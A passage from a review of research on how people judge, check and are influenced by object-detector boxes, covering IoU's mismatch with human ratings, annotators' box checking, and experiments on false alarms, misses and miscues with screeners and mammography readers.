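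IoU doesn't reflect the preference for the front because it depends only on area. The half of a box that contains a cat's head has the same area as the half that contains its tail. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists several related limits, including that IoU doesn't account for shapes, boundaries or centres. It also warns that a lenient pass mark can let through boxes that are far too large. Lowering the pass mark to 0.3 wouldn't fix the mismatch alone, because it would admit the small boxes that people don't accept as well as the large ones that they do. A separate score for how much of the object lies inside the box would probably fit these preferences better.

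IoU also penalises errors on small objects more heavily than people do. Moving a 12-pixel-wide box four pixels sideways reduces the IoU to 0.5, while the same move reduces it only to 0.94 for a box 120 pixels wide. For *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime*, Le Jeune and Mokraoui (2023) collected 3,136 ratings from 75 people, who judged how well a red box matched a correct green one. At the same IoU, people gave higher ratings to boxes on small objects. *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) reports that boxes with the same rating differed in IoU by more than 15% between small and large objects.

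Le Jeune and Mokraoui propose an adjusted score, SIoU, which is more forgiving when the boxes are small. With the settings that best fitted the ratings, it is:

SIoU = IoU^p, where p = 1 − 0.2 × exp(−s / 64)

Here s is the size of the boxes in pixels (the square root of their average area). The adjustment changes an IoU of 0.5 to 0.56 for 16-pixel boxes and to 0.51 for 128-pixel boxes. It modestly raised the rank correlation with people's ratings, from 0.674 to 0.701.

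These ratings may not carry over to ordinary use of a detector. Participants always saw the correct box, so they could judge the gap between two rectangles, and a four-pixel gap looks small whatever is inside. For the second half of the session, the researchers replaced the photographs with a black background, and the average response time fell from 10.3 seconds to 7.2. Le Jeune and Mokraoui take this as a sign that people had been considering the picture's content, but practice could also have made them faster, since the black backgrounds always came second.

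Whether people tolerate a badly drawn box around a small object may also depend on the type of error. In the surveys by Strafforello and colleagues, the smaller the object, the less willing people were to accept a box that was too small for it.

### How well people check boxes

People who prepare training images for detectors sometimes review boxes that a program has drawn. *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2016) tested this with five annotators, who had seen examples explaining IoU. They answered "yes" if they thought a box's IoU with the correct box, which they did not see, was at least 0.5. Of their "yes" answers, 14.8% were wrong, compared with 8.5% of their "no" answers, so they were slightly more lenient than the rule.

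The annotators behaved alike when the IoU was below 0.25 or above 0.75. Near 0.5, one tended to reject boxes that two others more often accepted, and they took 2.2 seconds per box instead of the average 1.6. Of all their errors, 48% involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture.

Even with training, people find it hard to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5. A box of the correct size has an IoU of 0.3 when it is shifted sideways by about 54% of its width, and 0.5 when it is shifted by about 33%. Simple rules don't help much. An annotator can't just check that the object fills half the box, for example, because a corkscrew lying diagonally fills very little of even a perfect box.

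Papadopoulos and colleagues also had the annotators name the type of error. "Part" meant the box contained only part of the object, and "container" meant it held the whole object plus some background. These are the small and large boxes that have the same IoU in the surveys. Naming the error took 2.4 seconds per box, so a developer can collect this information with less than a second of extra work. The researchers do not report how often the annotators chose the right type.

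Accepting some loose boxes did little harm to the detectors the researchers then trained. Those trained with the human answers scored about as well as those trained with simulated answers that followed the 0.5 rule exactly. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that most human mistakes involved borderline boxes, and that accepting or rejecting these made little difference. Hand-drawn boxes gave a better detector, with a mean average precision of 51% against 45%, but drawing them would have taken 33 to 53 hours instead of 5.8. Loose boxes can't explain the whole gap, because about one image in six still had no correctly placed box after the checking. The test also used the lenient pass mark of 0.5, so it would not have shown whether the new detectors drew less precise boxes.

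### When a box only has to point to something

If the user can see the objects, a box has done its job once the user knows which one it refers to. Crowding should make this harder, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that people take a box to mean whichever object is nearest to its centre. If the box moves sideways by a fraction a of its width, then:

IoU = (1 − a) / (1 + a)

If a second fish of the same size lies in the direction of the shift, with its centre d box-widths from the first, the box is nearer to the wrong fish once a is greater than d/2. If the fish are just touching, d is 1, so the box becomes ambiguous at a shift of half its width, which is an IoU of 0.33. If they overlap by a third of their width, this happens at an IoU of 0.5. If the gap between them is one fish-width, it doesn't happen until the box has moved completely off its own fish.

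This is only a geometric calculation, and people would probably do better because they can also use the size and shape of the box. But it gives a reason to expect that an IoU of 0.5 is good enough for pointing unless objects overlap. De Witte and colleagues did not test this, because they did not compare crowded pictures with sparse ones.

A misplaced box should also do more harm when the object is hard to recognise. Someone who sees a box beside a fish knows what it was meant to mark, but someone looking for a faint shadow on an X-ray may examine only the area inside the box. The aquarium experiment did not test this either.

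In an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) compared five ways for a simulated detector to show its answer to people looking for a "perfect T" among similar shapes. They describe the shapes in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*: the T had a centred crossbar, the others had off-centre ones, and all were grey on a cloudy grey background. Three of the displays were marks on the picture itself: a box, a heat map (colours that show where a target is likely) and a segmentation mask (which marks the target's own pixels). The other two, a histogram and a line of text, appeared beside the picture. The text gave only a rough location, such as the top left quadrant.

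Marks on the picture improved accuracy and speed more than text beside it did. This doesn't show how precise a mark has to be, because the text was less precise than the box, narrowing the search only to a quarter of the picture, and people also had to look away to read it. Outlining that quarter on the picture could have separated these effects.

The table gives the results by what the detector did. The times are for correct answers only.

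| Simulated detector's output | Accuracy without aid | Accuracy with aid | Time without aid (seconds) | Time with aid (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target correctly marked | 74% | over 90% | 4.3 | under 2.9 |
| No target, correctly no mark | 91% | about 91% | 5.85 | 6.0 |
| Target missed | 74% | 75% | 4.3 | about the same |
| No target, but a false mark | 91% | about the same | 5.85 | 6.2 |
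| Target missed and another shape marked | 74% | about 68% | 4.3 | 4.9 |

The original slides give 71% as the accuracy without aid in the last row. *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2020) gives 74%, which matches the other rows for pictures that contained a target.

A correct mark cut people's search time by about a third. The miscue in the last row is the only case in which the aid made people less accurate. In a crowded picture, a localization error can have much the same effect if the box ends up on a neighbouring object. Performance may therefore drop suddenly once a box marks the wrong object, instead of declining steadily as IoU falls, but confirming this would require an experiment in which boxes are moved by different distances.

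Misplaced marks could be a greater problem in augmented reality, where a headset overlays them on the wearer's view. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) studied how different cues in such a headset affected visual search, including when the automation made a mistake. Their title suggests that a cue can help people but still hold too much of their attention. Wearers who look only where the cue points may be less likely to notice a target just beside it.

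### When someone uses the box itself

In some jobs the box is the result. A biologist may use it to measure a fish, an editor may crop a photograph to it, and an annotator may save it as a label. The same IoU can then be harmless or serious, depending on the job. Here are three boxes with an IoU of 0.5, compared with the correct box:

| Box | Share of the correct area inside it | Error in length | Distance of its centre from the correct one |
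|---|---|---|---|
| Too large, same centre | 100% | 41% too long | 0 |
| Too small, same centre | 50% | 29% too short | 0 |
| Right size, shifted sideways | 67% | 0 | 33% of the width |

The large box, which people in the surveys preferred, is the best of the three for cropping because it keeps the whole object, but it is the worst for measuring. If a fish farmer used it to estimate weight from the cube of the length, the fish would seem 2.8 times as heavy as it is. The shifted box would give the right weight, even though a crop made with it would cut off a third of the fish.

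A robot that aims for the centre of the box would reach the middle of the fish with either of the centred boxes, but with the shifted box it would miss by a third of the fish's length. A person holding a net would see the fish and adjust, but a robot that relied only on the box could not. Developers of such systems therefore have more reason to care about the position of the box's centre than about IoU.

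These figures follow from the shapes of the boxes and apply when nobody corrects the boxes. A human check would reduce the errors only if people noticed and fixed them, and participants in the street-scene experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues mostly did not.

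## Do people notice a missed object as readily as a false box?

People generally notice a missed object less readily than a false box, at least when the object is hard to find. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,435 participants, who consistently overlooked a simulated detector's misses more often than its false boxes. The size of the difference is less certain, because many participants seem to have followed the boxes without checking them.

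### Five experiments with simulated boxes

The task was a version of the letter search from the earlier Sandia experiment. Participants had to say whether one of the ten letters in a picture was a perfect T or all ten were L-like shapes. Each person judged 120 pictures, about 60% of which contained a single T.

In Experiment 1 there were no boxes. In the other four, a blue box marked the letter that the detector had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers warned participants that the boxes might not always be right, and they gave no feedback on the answers. There were five possible combinations of picture and box:

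| Detector's output | Is there a T? | Where is the box? | Answer of someone who only checks for a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Around the T | Right |
| Correct rejection | No | No box | Right |
| False alarm | No | Around an L | Wrong |
| Miss | Yes | No box | Wrong |
| Miscue | Yes | Around an L | Right, by luck |

Without boxes, 37 people answered 80% of the pictures correctly and found about 74% of the Ts. For Experiment 2, the researchers divided 208 people into six groups. The groups' detectors were right on 50% to 95% of the pictures, and each made equal numbers of false alarms, misses and miscues. The last column of the next table gives the calculated score for someone who answered "T" whenever there was a box and "no T" whenever there wasn't.

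| Pictures the detector got right | Participants' correct answers | Correct answers from following the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% |
| 60% | 88% | 73% |
| 70% | 91% | 80% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

Even the worst detector helped, because the Ts were hard to find and a correct box saved people the search. With that detector, participants did far better than they would have by following the boxes alone, so they must have checked many of them. With the best detector, checking barely helped.

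### Which errors people caught

The next table shows how often people answered correctly when the detector was wrong. In each cell, the first figure is for false alarms and the second is for misses. The table leaves out miscues because some experiments didn't use them and people could get them right by luck. In Experiment 2, people answered fewer than 70% of the miscues correctly at every level of detector accuracy.

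| Condition | Detector 70% right | Detector 80% right | Detector 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 2:** equal numbers of all three errors | 94% / 66% | 97% / 67% | 89% / 52% |
| **Experiment 3:** only false alarms | 78% / – | 74% / – | 64% / – |
| Only misses | – / 48% | – / 43% | – / 37% |
| Two thirds false alarms, one third misses | 58% / 44% | 73% / 33% | 89% / 44% |
| Half false alarms, half misses | 66% / 41% | 58% / 30% | 62% / 36% |
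| One third false alarms, two thirds misses | 69% / 46% | 71% / 39% | 50% / 26% |
| **Experiment 4:** "all pictures matter" | 41% / 28% | 33% / 20% | 55% / 30% |
| "Pictures with a T matter most" | 49% / 28% | 43% / 29% | 54% / 35% |
| "Pictures without a T matter most" | 69% / 51% | 44% / 36% | 58% / 38% |
| **Experiment 5:** "look out for any error" | 49% / 35% | 64% / 35% | 63% / 41% |
| "Look out for false alarms" | 29% / 19% | 55% / 31% | 56% / 38% |
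| "Look out for misses" | 41% / 30% | 45% / 31% | 44% / 32% |

In all 30 groups that saw both kinds of error, people caught more false alarms than misses, by 8 to 45 percentage points.

The figures also vary a lot between experiments. The first group in Experiment 4 saw the same pictures as the participants in Experiment 2, and their instructions differed only by an extra reminder to categorise everything correctly. Yet they caught 33% to 55% of false alarms, compared with 89% to 97% in Experiment 2. All the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the likely reason for the gap is that only Experiment 2 required the site's "master" qualification, which goes to workers with a long record of good work. This requirement seems to have affected the results more than the detector's accuracy or the researchers' instructions did.

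With the detector that was 70% right, the first group in Experiment 4 caught an average of 41% of false alarms, with a standard deviation of 48 points. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is about 49 points, which would occur if everyone caught either all of the false alarms or none. So nearly everyone must have caught almost all or almost none of them, which means that about four in ten people checked the boxes.

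This group answered 83%, 87% and 92% of the pictures correctly with the three detectors, and would have scored 80%, 87% and 93% by just following the boxes. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 60%, but this rule couldn't remove people who followed the boxes without looking at the letters. Participants earned a flat $2 with no bonus for accuracy, and Matzen and colleagues name this lack of motivation as a major limitation. The direction of the difference between misses and false alarms is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

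### Why a miss is harder to catch

A false box shows the user where to check, and one look is enough to see that the letter inside is an L. A user who then answers "no T" without searching further is right, because in a false alarm, unlike a miscue, there is no T elsewhere in the picture.

A miss gives no such clue. The picture looks just like one the detector correctly left unmarked, so people can catch misses only by searching every unmarked picture, most of which usually contain no T. This is slow, since people working without help in the earlier Sandia experiment took almost six seconds to decide correctly that a picture had no target. The search can also fail, since people without boxes overlooked about a quarter of the Ts.

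People can therefore overlook a miss because they don't search or because they search and don't find the T. Response times in Experiment 3 suggest that both happened. People who accepted a false box answered faster than people who rejected one, so they probably hadn't looked properly. On misses, right and wrong answers took about equally long, which suggests that many people who answered wrongly had searched.

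A rough calculation separates the two causes:

share of misses caught = share of unmarked pictures searched × share of Ts that a search finds

If a search finds 74% of the Ts, as it did in Experiment 1, then the people in Experiment 2 who caught 52% of misses had searched about 70% of the unmarked pictures (0.52 / 0.74). The first group in Experiment 4, with the detector that was 70% right, caught 28%, which implies that they searched about 38%. That is close to the 41% of false alarms they caught. For these people, the gap between the two errors would almost disappear if the Ts were easy to find. (The figure for Experiment 2 may be too high, since its more careful workers would probably have found more than 74% of the Ts on their own.)

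Much of the asymmetry seems to come from how hard the target is to spot. The researchers made the letters hard to tell apart, so people had to examine them closely. An unmarked fish in a clear photograph is much easier to see, especially when the fish around it have boxes. In the aquarium experiment, trust fell by similar amounts whether the detector left out half the boxes or doubled their number, which suggests people noticed both problems.

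It is also unclear whether boxes make people worse at finding the targets that the detector misses. In Experiment 2, people shown boxes found fewer of these targets than the unaided group did, even though the unaided group had no master qualification. There was no such drop in the earlier Sandia experiment.

### Changing the mix of errors and the instructions

In Experiment 3, Matzen and colleagues gave some groups a detector that made only one kind of error. People whose detector only missed objects still caught fewer than half of the misses, even though experience had shown them what kind of error to expect.

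Other groups saw false alarms and misses in different proportions. With the detector that was 90% right, people caught 89% of false alarms when these made up two thirds of the errors, and 50% when they made up one third. The corresponding figures for misses were 44% and 26%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think that false alarms kept people alert because they were easier to notice and reminded people that the detector could be wrong.

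This is plausible, but the pattern did not hold at the other levels of accuracy. With the detector that was 70% right, people caught slightly fewer false alarms when there were more of them. Each group had only about 30 people, and many caught nearly all or nearly none of the errors. With a standard deviation of 45 points, the average for 32 people has a margin of error of about 16 points, so some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

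Experiments 4 and 5 tested whether instructions could help. In Experiment 4, the researchers told people that the pictures with a T mattered most, that the pictures without one mattered most, or that all of them mattered. In Experiment 5, they warned people to watch for false alarms, misses or any error. The averages below combine the three levels of detector accuracy.

| Instruction | False alarms caught | Misses caught |
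|---|---|---|
| All pictures matter | 43% | 26% |
| Pictures with a T matter most | 49% | 31% |
| Pictures without a T matter most | 57% | 42% |
| Look out for any error | 59% | 37% |
| Look out for false alarms | 47% | 29% |
| Look out for misses | 43% | 31% |

People caught the most misses when they had read that pictures without a T mattered most, significantly more than when they were reminded that all pictures mattered. Matzen and colleagues suggest that people took the instruction to mean pictures without a box and searched those more thoroughly. In support, people in this condition who failed to find a missed T had spent longer on the picture than people who failed in the other two conditions of Experiment 4.

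A general warning about errors also helped with both kinds, compared with the reminder. A warning specifically about misses did not, which is odd because it should have led people to check the same unmarked pictures. Perhaps warning people about something hard to find does little when they have no reason to make the effort. Even with the best instruction, people failed to notice more than half of the missed objects.

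### Why a better detector's errors are easier to overlook

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

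Ts were not rare in the Sandia experiments. But a user who has already seen that there is no box is searching a different set of pictures, and in that set Ts can be very rare. With r for the share of target pictures in which the detector marks something, f for its false-alarm rate and p for the share of all pictures that contain a target:

share of unmarked pictures with a target = (1 − r)·p / ((1 − r)·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p))

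In Experiment 2, this share was 42% with the worst detector, 25% with the one that was 70% right, 8% with the one that was 90% right and 4% with the best. The alarm described earlier catches 90% of targets and goes off in 10% of the cases without one. If half of all cases contain a target, one in ten of the cases where the alarm doesn't go off contains one. If one case in a hundred contains a target, the share is about one in 900.

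False boxes also become rare as the detector improves. In Experiment 2, 56% of the worst detector's boxes were around an L, compared with 6% of the best detector's. Someone who has just seen a long run of correct boxes has little reason to inspect the next one. People caught significantly fewer false alarms with the best detector than with the worst, even though checking a box takes only a glance.

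The later experiments support this less clearly. In Experiment 3, when the detector made only false alarms or only misses, people tended to catch fewer errors as it improved, but the trend was not significant. In Experiment 4, they caught more false alarms when the detector was 90% right than when it was 80% right. Many of these workers were not checking the boxes at all, so there was less room for a decline. Each person also had few errors to catch, with only four of each kind from the 90% detector in Experiments 2, 4 and 5, and two of each kind from the 95% detector in Experiment 2.

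*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Small studies reported larger shifts toward "absent", so the average shift may be too high. One explanation is that people use one threshold for how much evidence they need to call something a target and another for how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, they demand more evidence and may also give up sooner.

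Giving up sooner cannot fully explain why people miss rare targets. In *No stone unturned*, people had to rotate virtual cubes to find a T on one of their sides. They missed the T more often when it was rare, but they did not answer "absent" any faster.

People may also miss rare objects because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 pictures. A T appeared in 10% of the pictures for one group and in half for the other. After a quarter of the pictures, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained the errors better than the rarity of the targets did. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect.

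Their result does not fit neatly with the findings of Caruso and colleagues. Mind wandering led to more misses and more false alarms, so it should make people worse at telling targets from other objects, but that ability did not reliably change across the 29 publications. The difference between the two explanations also matters in practice, because a user who has become too ready to answer "absent" might benefit from a reminder that targets do occur, while one whose mind has wandered may just need a break.

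Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "absent" in studies where participants learned after every picture whether they had been right. Matzen and colleagues gave no feedback, so rarity may have had a weaker effect in their experiments than in many laboratory studies. But people who use a detector at work often don't get immediate feedback either, so the experiments may be fairly realistic in this respect.

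In Experiment 2, people were less likely to catch each miss when the detector was more accurate, but they overlooked fewer misses in total. They overlooked about four of the 12 misses made by the detector that was 70% right, and about two of the four made by the detector that was 90% right.

### Overlooked errors and estimates of accuracy

Someone who overlooks a miss also can't tell that the detector made one, and so can overestimate its accuracy. With the worst detector in Experiment 2, a person who checked every box but never found an unmarked T would have noticed 40 of the detector's 60 errors, and might have concluded that it was right 67% of the time instead of 50%.

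At the end, the researchers asked participants how often the detector had been right. Of the 208 people in Experiment 2, 68 chose the correct figure, 42 guessed too high and 98 guessed too low. (The options were multiples of ten, so nobody with the 95% detector could choose its exact accuracy.) More high guesses might have been expected, since people overlooked many errors. Perhaps the errors they did notice stuck in their minds.

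Among people who used the worst detector, those who overestimated its performance answered correctly on 67% of the pictures it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly and 78.5% for those who underestimated it. All three groups were equally accurate when the detector was right. Matzen and colleagues conclude that some people overestimated the detector because they had noticed fewer of its errors. Alternatively, people who thought highly of the detector may have searched less.

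### A false box and a miss in the same picture

A miscue combines the two errors, since the system misses the real target and puts a box around something else. It might do more harm than the sum of the two because the false box draws attention away from the target. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested this in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants had up to five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Two thirds of the trays had one faulty bar, and the rest had none.

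Before each tray, participants read a message from a simulated AI system saying that the chocolate was faulty or okay. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The system was right on 70% of the trays, and the rest were equally divided between misses, false alarms and miscues. In a miscue, the message correctly said "faulty" but the box was around a sound bar. Experiment 2 used only fractures, the hardest fault to see, and gave these error rates:

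| System's output | Errors with message only | Errors with message and box | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 32.7% | 1.9% | −30.8 |
| Correct rejection | 2.8% | 2.2% | −0.6 |
| False alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% | −2.8 |
| Miss | 43.1% | 50.9% | +7.8 |
| Miscue | 29.3% | 54.1% | +24.8 |

Only the changes for correct detections and miscues were statistically significant. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, reports that the combined error had a larger effect than the two separate errors added together. The combined figure was 24.8, and the sum was 7.8 − 2.8 = 5.0. In Experiment 1, which also included easier faults, the corresponding figures were 10.2 and 2.8.

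But these figures measure how much worse people did with the boxes than with the message alone. The final error rates, 54.1% for miscues and 50.9% for misses, were not significantly different. Errors rose more for miscues mainly because people had done better on those trays with the message alone, which correctly indicated a fault. Müller and colleagues point this out and conclude that miscues were no more of a problem than misses. The experiment does show that a misplaced box can cancel the benefit of a correct warning.

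Eye tracking helps to explain why. On miscue trays in Experiment 2, the box cut the time people spent looking at the rest of the tray from 2.6 seconds to 1.6. They looked at the fault on 54% of these trays, compared with 75% when there was no box. Many people seem to have checked the box, seen a sound bar and decided the system was wrong about the whole tray. The same shortcut worked well for false alarms, where the box saved people a second without increasing their errors.

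On misses, people looked at the fault on about 68% of the trays in both halves of the experiment. In the half with boxes, they reported a fault on only 49% of these trays, so on at least 19% they looked at or very near the fault and still called the chocolate okay. An eye tracker counts even a passing glance as a look, but the result is further evidence that people can search and still overlook a miss.

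Neither these experiments nor those by Matzen and colleagues included pictures with several targets, which are common in ordinary object detection. In such pictures, a user may see that one box is correct and stop looking for unmarked objects. Müller and colleagues mention a related study in which some trays had several faults and the system highlighted only some of them. Most participants kept searching, but a few stopped once the system had highlighted one fault.

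## How do wrong marks affect baggage screeners and radiologists?

Experiments with airport screeners and with readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) suggest that professionals reject many wrong marks but can still overlook a target because a mark is in the wrong place or missing. The participants did these jobs for a living, so neither inexperience nor the low motivation of some online workers explains their errors.

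### A knife in a bag marked for explosives

Some airports use software that draws a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be explosive. The software isn't built to detect guns or knives, so screeners have to find those themselves. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the software frames a harmless item in a bag that also contains a gun or a knife. They call this a miscue, although the software hasn't missed anything it was built to detect.

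The researchers recruited 112 certified screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 colour images of cabin bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. They had 15 seconds per bag. They had to click on a threat to report it, so correctly guessing that a bag contained one was not enough.

The simulated detector drew a frame around 48 of the 64 bombs (75%) and around something harmless in 32 of the 470 bags without bombs (7%). These rates are realistic for current equipment. The three groups of screeners differed only in which bags had the 32 wrong frames.

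| Group | Wrong frames in harmless bags | Wrong frames in bags with a gun or knife | Bombs found | Stated trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 93% | 2.86 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 32 | 92% | 3.02 |
| Both | 16 | 16 | 90% | 3.04 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how many bombs they found or in their stated trust. But the two groups that saw miscues found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than the group that saw only false alarms. Miscues had less effect on the search for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, though the group that saw both kinds of error also found fewer guns than the false-alarm group.

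The loss in bags with a wrong frame was probably larger than 8 points, because that figure averages over all the knives a group saw. In the miscues-only group, half of the knives were in bags with a wrong frame. If the wrong frames did no harm in the other bags, an overall loss of 8 points means a loss of about 16 points in the bags that had them. In the group that saw both errors, a quarter of the knives were in bags with a wrong frame, so the loss in those bags would be about 32 points under the same assumption.

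Oddly, miscues hurt performance at least as much in the mixed group, which saw half as many of them. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the miscues-only group learned that a wrong frame always meant there was a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag, whereas in the mixed group it meant this only half the time. The result could also be due to chance, since each group had only about 33 people and the two did not differ significantly. Anyone in the miscues-only group who had fully grasped the rule could have kept searching each wrongly framed bag until they found the weapon, yet the group still found fewer knives than people who had no such hint.

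The researchers think that a miscue may cause screeners to stop searching. Response times did not differ between the groups, which seems to count against this, but screeners who spent time on the frame would have had less time for the rest of the bag. Huegli and colleagues did not track eye movements. Müller and colleagues did in their chocolate-bar experiments, and found that a misplaced box reduced the time people spent looking elsewhere.

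### Why stated trust did not fall

The three versions were equally good at detecting explosives, since they framed the same number of bombs and made the same number of false alarms. A frame around a harmless object counts as a false alarm whether or not there is a knife beside it. Huegli and colleagues argue that the screeners based their trust on how well the detector found explosives. If so, they had no reason to trust one version less than another.

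The screeners also received no feedback during the main test, so those who missed a knife had no new reason to trust the detector less. Even those who found the knife may not have blamed the detector, which was not supposed to find knives. The trust questionnaire was therefore unlikely to show the harm measured in the screeners' performance.

Based on the published intervals, trust could be anywhere from about half a point lower to 0.8 points higher in the miscues-only group than in the false-alarms-only group. A large fall in trust with miscues is therefore unlikely, but the scores are too imprecise to show that trust was identical in the two groups.

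Screeners in the miscues-only group stated about the same trust as the others but were less likely to report the contents of a wrong frame as a threat. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence that screeners were checking the frames. They note that only 48 of the 80 frames were correct, which makes it hard to become complacent.

Trust was low in all three groups, at about 3 out of 7, even though the detector was right about 91% of the bags. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave screeners the same questionnaire in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* and found a higher average, 4.27, for an aid that was right about only 75% of the images. That aid raised an alarm for every target, though sometimes in the wrong place, while the explosives detector raised no alarm for a quarter of the bombs. Screeners may care more about misses than about overall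 accuracy, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to settle this.

### A larger effect in students

Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan found a much stronger miscue effect in 2005. As Huegli and colleagues describe the experiment, students searched greyscale X-ray images for knives with an aid that marked possible locations. Correct marks helped, especially when the aid was highly reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place.

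Comparing "most" with 8 points exaggerates the difference between students and screeners, because the screeners' figure includes knives in bags without a miscue. But even 16 points would be much smaller than the students' loss. Expertise is the obvious explanation, but the images and detectors differed too. Huegli and colleagues used colour images, which make prohibited objects stand out. Their detector was also for bombs, so a screener who dismissed its mark had ruled out only a bomb, while a student who dismissed a knife detector's mark might reasonably have concluded that there was no knife.

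*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005), a dissertation from the same year, compared a green circle around a possible target with a green border around the whole image. The circle narrows the search, but it can also cause "attentional tunneling", in which people concentrate on the marked spot and neglect the rest. Overall, people used the circle better than the border. A good detector can also help train beginners. People who had worked with an aid did better after Goh removed it than people who had never had one, and the benefit was greatest after the more reliable circle. This may be because people with the circle had spent longer looking at the targets, according to eye-movement data, and so had more chance to learn what they looked like.

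### Mammograms that the AI got wrong

The mammography experiment allows a more direct comparison because the same people read the same images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

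The readers first judged 60 cases on their own. Six weeks later, they judged them again with a commercial AI system from Lunit that scored suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring at least 10. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14, and it falsely marked 14 healthy cases and left the other six unmarked.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers a reader picks out for further tests, and specificity is the share of healthy women the reader does not call back. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot.

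| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity, healthy cases with false marks | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of a fixation, healthy cases with false marks | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers without the AI but only five or six with it. The letter-search experiments showed harm in the same direction, with people often overlooking what the detector had missed, but this study compared each reader's result with their own earlier one.

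False marks, by contrast, came with better decisions. A typical reader wanted to call back 11 of the 14 healthy women when reading alone, and 8 or 9 when the AI had put false marks on their images. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one healthy case with three marks. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, and two did with AI. The marks' low scores (35, 35 and 10) may have reassured them. Readers may also have considered only the marked spots and dismissed them, so they no longer flagged other spots they would have wrongly suspected on their own.

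A simpler possibility is that readers became less willing to call anyone back in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the marks had no influence. The design cannot rule this out because every reader did the unaided round first. However, the share of women whom readers wanted to call back fell by 32 percentage points for the unmarked cancers and by only 18 for the falsely marked healthy cases. General reluctance might explain part of both falls, but the larger one suggests that the lack of a mark on the cancer also mattered.

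Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" (in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The eye-tracking difference, 11 fixations instead of about 12 in a 25-second reading, seems too small to be the whole explanation. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it, much as people in the chocolate experiment looked at a fracture and still passed the tray.

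Taib and colleagues also describe these as cases in which the AI failed to highlight the correct area. That could mean the AI marked the wrong area or marked nothing, so the results for the 14 missed cancers may not show the effect of either error alone.

Reading time rose with the number of marks, from a median of 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Cases that attract many marks may also be harder to read, so the marks did not necessarily cause the whole delay.

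The 32-point loss applies to cancers that the AI misses, so whether AI helps overall depends on how often it misses them. If it misses 10% of cancers, readers lose 3.2 points across all cancers and would need to gain about 3.6 points on the marked ones to compensate. If it misses 20%, they would need to gain 8 points. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the study by Taib and colleagues, *Radiology* published another in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. The two results are compatible if the gains on correctly marked cancers outweighed the losses on the ones the AI missed.

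A narrower search isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast but spent longer on the cancers, while their average sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. The harm from a narrow search is so visible in Taib and colleagues' results because they selected far more AI errors than a reader would normally see.

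### Does it help to search before seeing the marks?

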